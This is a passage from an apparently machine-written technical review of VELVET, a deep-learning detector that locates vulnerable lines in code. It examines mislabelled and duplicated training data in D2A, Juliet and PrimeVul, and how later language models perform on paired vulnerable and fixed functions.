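Neither study tested VELVET, and both examined detection, which doesn't require a model to identify a line. VELVET's 99.6% shows that it can find the labelled line in Juliet functions, which is harder to do with irrelevant features than detection is. But these functions are short, with a median of 9 lines in the data Suneja and colleagues used, compared with 36 for D2A. And because Juliet's programs come from templates, a model could learn where a template usually puts the flaw without learning why that line is dangerous.

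Evidence from other detectors also points to a wide gap between Juliet and real code. *From Lab to Reality* (2025) trained LineVul, a Transformer-based detector, on different datasets and tested it on Juliet. Its F1 was 94.5% after training on Juliet, 53.1% after training on Devign, and zero after training on Big-Vul. Devign and Big-Vul are both datasets of real code.

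## What later work on the datasets means for VELVET

Before VELVET, two of its authors, Ding and Ray, had helped raise doubts about learned detectors and their data. *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (Chakraborty, Krishna, Ding and Ray, 2020) tested four published detectors, with reported accuracies of up to 95%, on code from real projects such as Chromium and Debian. Used as originally trained, the detectors performed about 73% worse on average than reported. After retraining on real code, they were still about 54% worse. VulDeePecker's precision, for example, fell from a published 86.9% to 11.1% on the real code, and retraining raised it only to 17.7%.

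According to the study, both the data and the models were at fault. Up to 68% of the examples in earlier datasets were duplicates, so the same code could appear in both training and testing. The models had also learned features unrelated to the vulnerabilities, such as particular variable and function names.

Ding and colleagues cite this study as a reason not to rely on synthetic data, and they responded by fine-tuning on D2A. But two of the study's other objections also apply, at least partly, to D2A. One is that a model trained on a static analyzer's labels inherits the analyzer's false alarms. D2A removes many of these, though not all, by comparing warnings before and after a fix. The other is that a dataset in which nearly half the functions are vulnerable does not resemble real software, and about half of VELVET's D2A sample is vulnerable.

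Chakraborty and colleagues also built a detector, ReVeal, using a program graph, de-duplicated data and a better balance of examples. It beat the best earlier detector by up to 33.6% in precision and 128.4% in recall. *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets* (2024) later evaluated ReVeal and three other detectors using the complete source code of ten projects instead of selected functions. Precision fell by as much as 95 percentage points and F1 by as much as 91.

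### How many of D2A's labels are right

Zheng and colleagues checked 57 of D2A's labels by hand, with two reviewers for each. They chose mostly positives, the warnings labelled as real bugs, because those mattered most for their purpose. The reviewers agreed with 30 of the 57 labels (53%), including 13 of the 16 negatives but only 17 of the 41 positives (41%). The figure for positives is more relevant to VELVET, because its vulnerable functions come from them.

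They upheld 9 of the 17 integer overflows and 2 of the 11 buffer overruns. These two types make up 87% of VELVET's D2A sample. Weighting the two rates by each type's share of that sample again gives a combined rate of about 41%, although the counts are too small for much confidence.

A second check came out lower. Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023), in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, examined 70 randomly chosen vulnerable entries from D2A and judged 28.6% of the labels correct. Their standard was fairly lenient. They asked whether the code was relevant to the reported flaw, not whether an attacker could exploit it, and they counted ambiguous cases as correct. They traced the errors to two sources:

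- Many of the selected commits did not fix a vulnerability. A message containing the word "memory", for instance, need not describe a fix to an unsafe memory operation.
- Most of the analyzer's warnings were false. More than 97% of those in D2A belonged to its least reliable class.

With samples this small, the two estimates are compatible. Their 95% intervals overlap, at about 26% to 57% for the first and 18% to 39% for the second.

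Neither figure necessarily applies to VELVET's sample of about 2,500 vulnerable functions, drawn from D2A's 18,653 positives. The sample's labels would be more accurate if the selection favoured sound warnings, but the VELVET paper describes no filter for doubtful labels. Although it says that D2A's makers put much manual effort into making the labels accurate, the label check that Zheng and colleagues report covers only those 57 examples.

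If the rates did carry over, between 38 and 55 of the 133 functions labelled vulnerable in VELVET's test set would contain the flaw that their label describes. VELVET picked the labelled line in 58, so some of its successes would be lines where Infer had raised a false alarm. Because the training labels come from the same process, the model could even have learned patterns typical of these false alarms. Its accuracy on real flaws could be higher or lower than 43.6%, and the published results don't show which. The 43.6% directly measures how often VELVET finds the line of an Infer warning that disappeared after a suspected fix.

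When Croft and colleagues corrected the D2A labels in a test set, the precision of another detector, LineVul, fell by 80%.

### Duplicates in D2A and Juliet

Croft and colleagues also found that only 2.1% of D2A's entries were unique. They counted entries with the same label as duplicates if they were identical or differed only slightly, for example by a few statements. Each unique function had 57 duplicates on average. D2A stores a separate entry for each warning, so a function with several flagged lines appears several times. It may appear again in later versions of the project. When the researchers removed test functions that had near copies in the training data, LineVul's recall on D2A fell from 63.0% to 4.9%.

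That figure does not apply to VELVET, because Ding and colleagues used a subset of unique functions. They do not say how different two functions had to be to count as unique, so near copies may remain. Any near copies most likely come from FFmpeg and libav, since libav began as a copy of FFmpeg's code. Zheng and colleagues left FFmpeg out of one of their experiments for this reason. But VELVET did nearly as well on httpd, a project left out of its training, so near copies probably explain little of its score on D2A.

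In Juliet, by contrast, all 70 of the labels that Croft and colleagues sampled were correct, as one would expect of planted flaws, but only 16.3% of the entries were unique. Removing near copies from the test set lowered LineVul's recall on Juliet from 94.5% to 79.9%. The VELVET paper does not mention removing duplicates from Juliet, so VELVET's 99.6% on Juliet is probably inflated too, by an unknown amount.

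### PrimeVul

Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) took up the same problems on a larger scale in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, which appeared at ICSE 2025, a leading software engineering conference. The team included Ding and Ray, who had also worked on VELVET. The paper covers language models trained on code, and its main product is PrimeVul, a dataset of 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 non-vulnerable functions.

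Most earlier datasets start from commits that fix a security flaw and label every function changed by the commit as vulnerable. But programmers often change other functions in the same commit, perhaps to tidy the code or to match a new way of calling the repaired function. PrimeVul uses narrower rules. A function counts as vulnerable if it is the only one the commit changed, or if the flaw's entry in the US National Vulnerability Database names it. It also counts if the entry names its file and the commit changed no other function in that file.

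The table shows how often human reviewers agreed with the vulnerable labels and how many vulnerable test functions were exact copies of training functions. The label figures for BigVul, CrossVul, CVEfixes and DiverseVul come from an earlier study that the paper cites.

| Dataset | Correct labels | Copied test functions |
|---|---|---|
| Devign (CodeXGLUE version) | 24.0% | 0.6% |
| BigVul | 25.0% | 12.7% |
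| VulnPatchPairs | 36.0% | not reported |
| CrossVul | 47.8% | not reported |
| CVEfixes | 51.7% | 18.9% |
| DiverseVul | 60.0% | 3.3% |
| SVEN (labelled by hand) | 94.0% | not reported |
| PrimeVul, two labelling rules | 86.0% and 92.0% | 0% |

Such percentages depend heavily on the reviewers' standard. Croft and colleagues judged 80% of Devign's labels correct, while Ding, Fu and colleagues judged 24% correct because they required the function itself to contain a security flaw. By that standard, the share of D2A's labels judged correct might fall below 28.6%.

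In the best-known result, StarCoder2, a language model with seven billion parameters, had an F1 of 68.26% when Ding, Fu and colleagues trained and tested it on BigVul, but 3.09% when they tested the same model on PrimeVul. Part of that drop comes from the mismatch between training and test data, since training on PrimeVul raised the F1 to 18.05%, which is still poor. The model's accuracy stayed near 97% throughout, but a program that labeled every function as not vulnerable would be 97.3% accurate on PrimeVul's test set.

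### The paired test

PrimeVul also contains pairs of vulnerable functions and their repaired versions, which share at least 80% of their text. A model gets a pair right only if it flags the vulnerable version and clears the repaired one. A model that reacts to the general look of risky code will tend to give both versions the same answer. StarCoder2 got 2.3% of the pairs right and cleared both versions in 88.3%.

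OpenAI's GPT-4, asked to reason step by step, got 12.94% of the pairs right, while random guessing got 22.70%. The result is now old, and the comparison with guessing makes GPT-4 look worse than it was. A guesser gives the two versions different answers about half the time, but GPT-4 did so in only 21% of the pairs. Of those, it got 73 right and 47 reversed, slightly better than chance.

Ding, Fu and colleagues suggest that the task itself may be part of the problem. Having a model decide from one function alone whether code is vulnerable "may be asking an impossible question", because the answer often depends on the rest of the program. They recommend giving models this wider context.

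### What the objections mean for VELVET

The PrimeVul study tested neither VELVET nor D2A, so its scores are not direct evidence about either. Its objections can still be checked against VELVET's design.

On D2A, VELVET already followed two of PrimeVul's recommendations by removing duplicate functions and testing on the newest code. PrimeVul also keeps all functions from one commit on the same side of the split. VELVET's data is ordered by date, so only a commit on the boundary could end up on both sides.

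Doubts about the labels remain, and VELVET still lacks context because it processes only one function at a time. Missing context matters less when the function is already known to be vulnerable, because the model then only has to find the most suspicious line. In the mixed test, it also has to determine whether the function is vulnerable.

VELVET has no published score on pairs of a vulnerable function and its repaired version, although D2A includes both. The VELVET paper calls its 2,500 non-vulnerable functions "counterparts" of the vulnerable ones. If these are the repaired versions, the mixed test already contained many such pairs, and scoring the two functions in each pair together would have shown whether VELVET reacts to the flaw or to the surrounding code.

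The last objection is that more than half of VELVET's D2A test functions were vulnerable, against 2.7% in PrimeVul's test set. Suppose VELVET examined 1,000 functions, 30 of them vulnerable, and kept its D2A rates. Of the vulnerable functions, it would flag 48.1% and locate the labelled line in 30.1%. It would also flag about 20 of every 98 sound functions.

| VELVET's output | Vulnerable functions (30) | Sound functions (970) |
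|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 14 | 198 |
| Not flagged | 16 | 772 |

Of the 212 alarms, 14 would be true, and 9 of those would point to the labelled line. A developer would have to check about 24 alarms for each correct line. Precision would fall from 76.2% to about 7% with the same model, because there would be many more sound functions to flag by mistake.

The number of false alarms is uncertain because the rate rests on only 98 functions, and its 95% interval corresponds to roughly 120 to 275 false alarms. The model could also be made to raise fewer alarms, for instance by requiring a line's score to beat the dummy node's by some margin, or by training on a more realistic mix of sound and flawed functions. VELVET reports neither. The PrimeVul paper proposes measuring the share of flaws a detector misses when it may flag at most 0.5% of sound functions, which would be about 5 of the 970 here.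 Under that limit, StarCoder2 missed 89.6% of the flaws even after training on PrimeVul.

### Current models on paired functions

The agents that Pinzger and colleagues tested on PrimeVul pairs could search a whole repository, which gave them the wider context that the PrimeVul paper called for. With Opus 5.5, they were right on 73% of vulnerable functions and raised false alarms on 54% of repaired ones, so they must have handled both versions correctly in between 19% and 46% of the pairs. Even the lower limit is above GPT-4's 12.94%, although the agents had a harder task because they also had to name the right statement and explain it.

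A test without the repository had similar results. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026) gave four language models 64 pairs of functions from SVEN. Each pair involved a use-after-free flaw, in which a program uses memory it has already released. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 each classified 59% of the functions correctly, where guessing would get about 50%. The published rates imply that GPT-5.6 Sol labelled both functions correctly in roughly 23% of the pairs and both wrongly in about 5%. It therefore told the vulnerable and fixed versions apart more reliably than GPT-4 had on PrimeVul, though the datasets differ and 64 pairs is a small sample.

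The remaining errors are more often false alarms than missed flaws. Hu and colleagues ran a larger experiment comparing the verdicts of six models, including Sonnet 5 and several smaller ones, on 1,468 functions. All six wrongly flagged the same 103 safe functions and missed the same 37 real flaws. The models often made the same reasoning mistake on a vulnerable function and on its repaired version.

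### Newer work on lines and root causes

Researchers still use VELVET as a baseline for statement-level localization. *DCVD* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines a graph network, which processes the syntax tree and control flow, with a language model's written explanation of the code. Unlike VELVET, it merges the two sources inside the network and trains on function and line labels together. On BigVul, it ranked a vulnerable line first in 93.8% of cases, compared with 86.1% for VELVET.

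Tang and colleagues tested VELVET only on BigVul, where its score is about twice its 43.6% on D2A. This does not mean that VELVET finds real flaws twice as well as its makers thought. BigVul can mark several lines in one function as vulnerable, which makes a correct first choice easier. According to the PrimeVul paper, about three-quarters of BigVul's vulnerable labels are wrong, and StarCoder2 scored high on BigVul but not on PrimeVul.

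Their results are more useful on how to combine two kinds of information. On 30% of the test set, the full system had a top-1 accuracy of 92.9%. Replacing its merging method with simple concatenation reduced this to 78.9%, slightly below the 79.2% and 80.8% it reached with one source or the other removed. In that network, a second source helped only if the model could relate it closely to the first. VELVET argues for keeping the two networks separate until the end. Tang and colleagues did not test an ensemble of their own two branches, so their results don't show which approach works better.

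Other researchers now ask models for the root cause as well as the line. In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten language models on 114 real flaws and their repaired versions. They gave each model the surrounding code, including callers, called functions and type definitions, and asked it for a verdict and a cause. GPT-5 then compared the stated cause with a reference that human experts had verified. Judged against human assessments of a sample, GPT-5 was wrong in 9% of the cases it marked as mismatches and 1.5% of those it marked as matches.

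Of the correct verdicts, 30.3% rested on wrong reasoning. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called a function vulnerable but attributed this to a call to `sprintf`. The actual flaw was a call to `strncpy` that read beyond the end of its source, and the model had described that call as good practice. A developer who followed the report would have repaired the wrong line. Suneja and colleagues found a similar problem in graph networks, where a correct verdict did not depend on the flaw.

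To reduce such errors, Lu and colleagues trained a model with eight billion parameters to write its analysis as a graph that links each step to the earlier steps it depends on. They rewarded the model for a complete chain of reasoning as well as a correct conclusion. When the prompt specified the type of flaw, the model scored 78.9%, against 76.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Lu and colleagues note that language models have also found previously unknown flaws that conventional tools missed. These flaws have no label to match, so security engineers confirm a reported flaw by building an input that triggers it or a patch that removes it. Either one is stronger evidence than a warning that disappeared after a commit.
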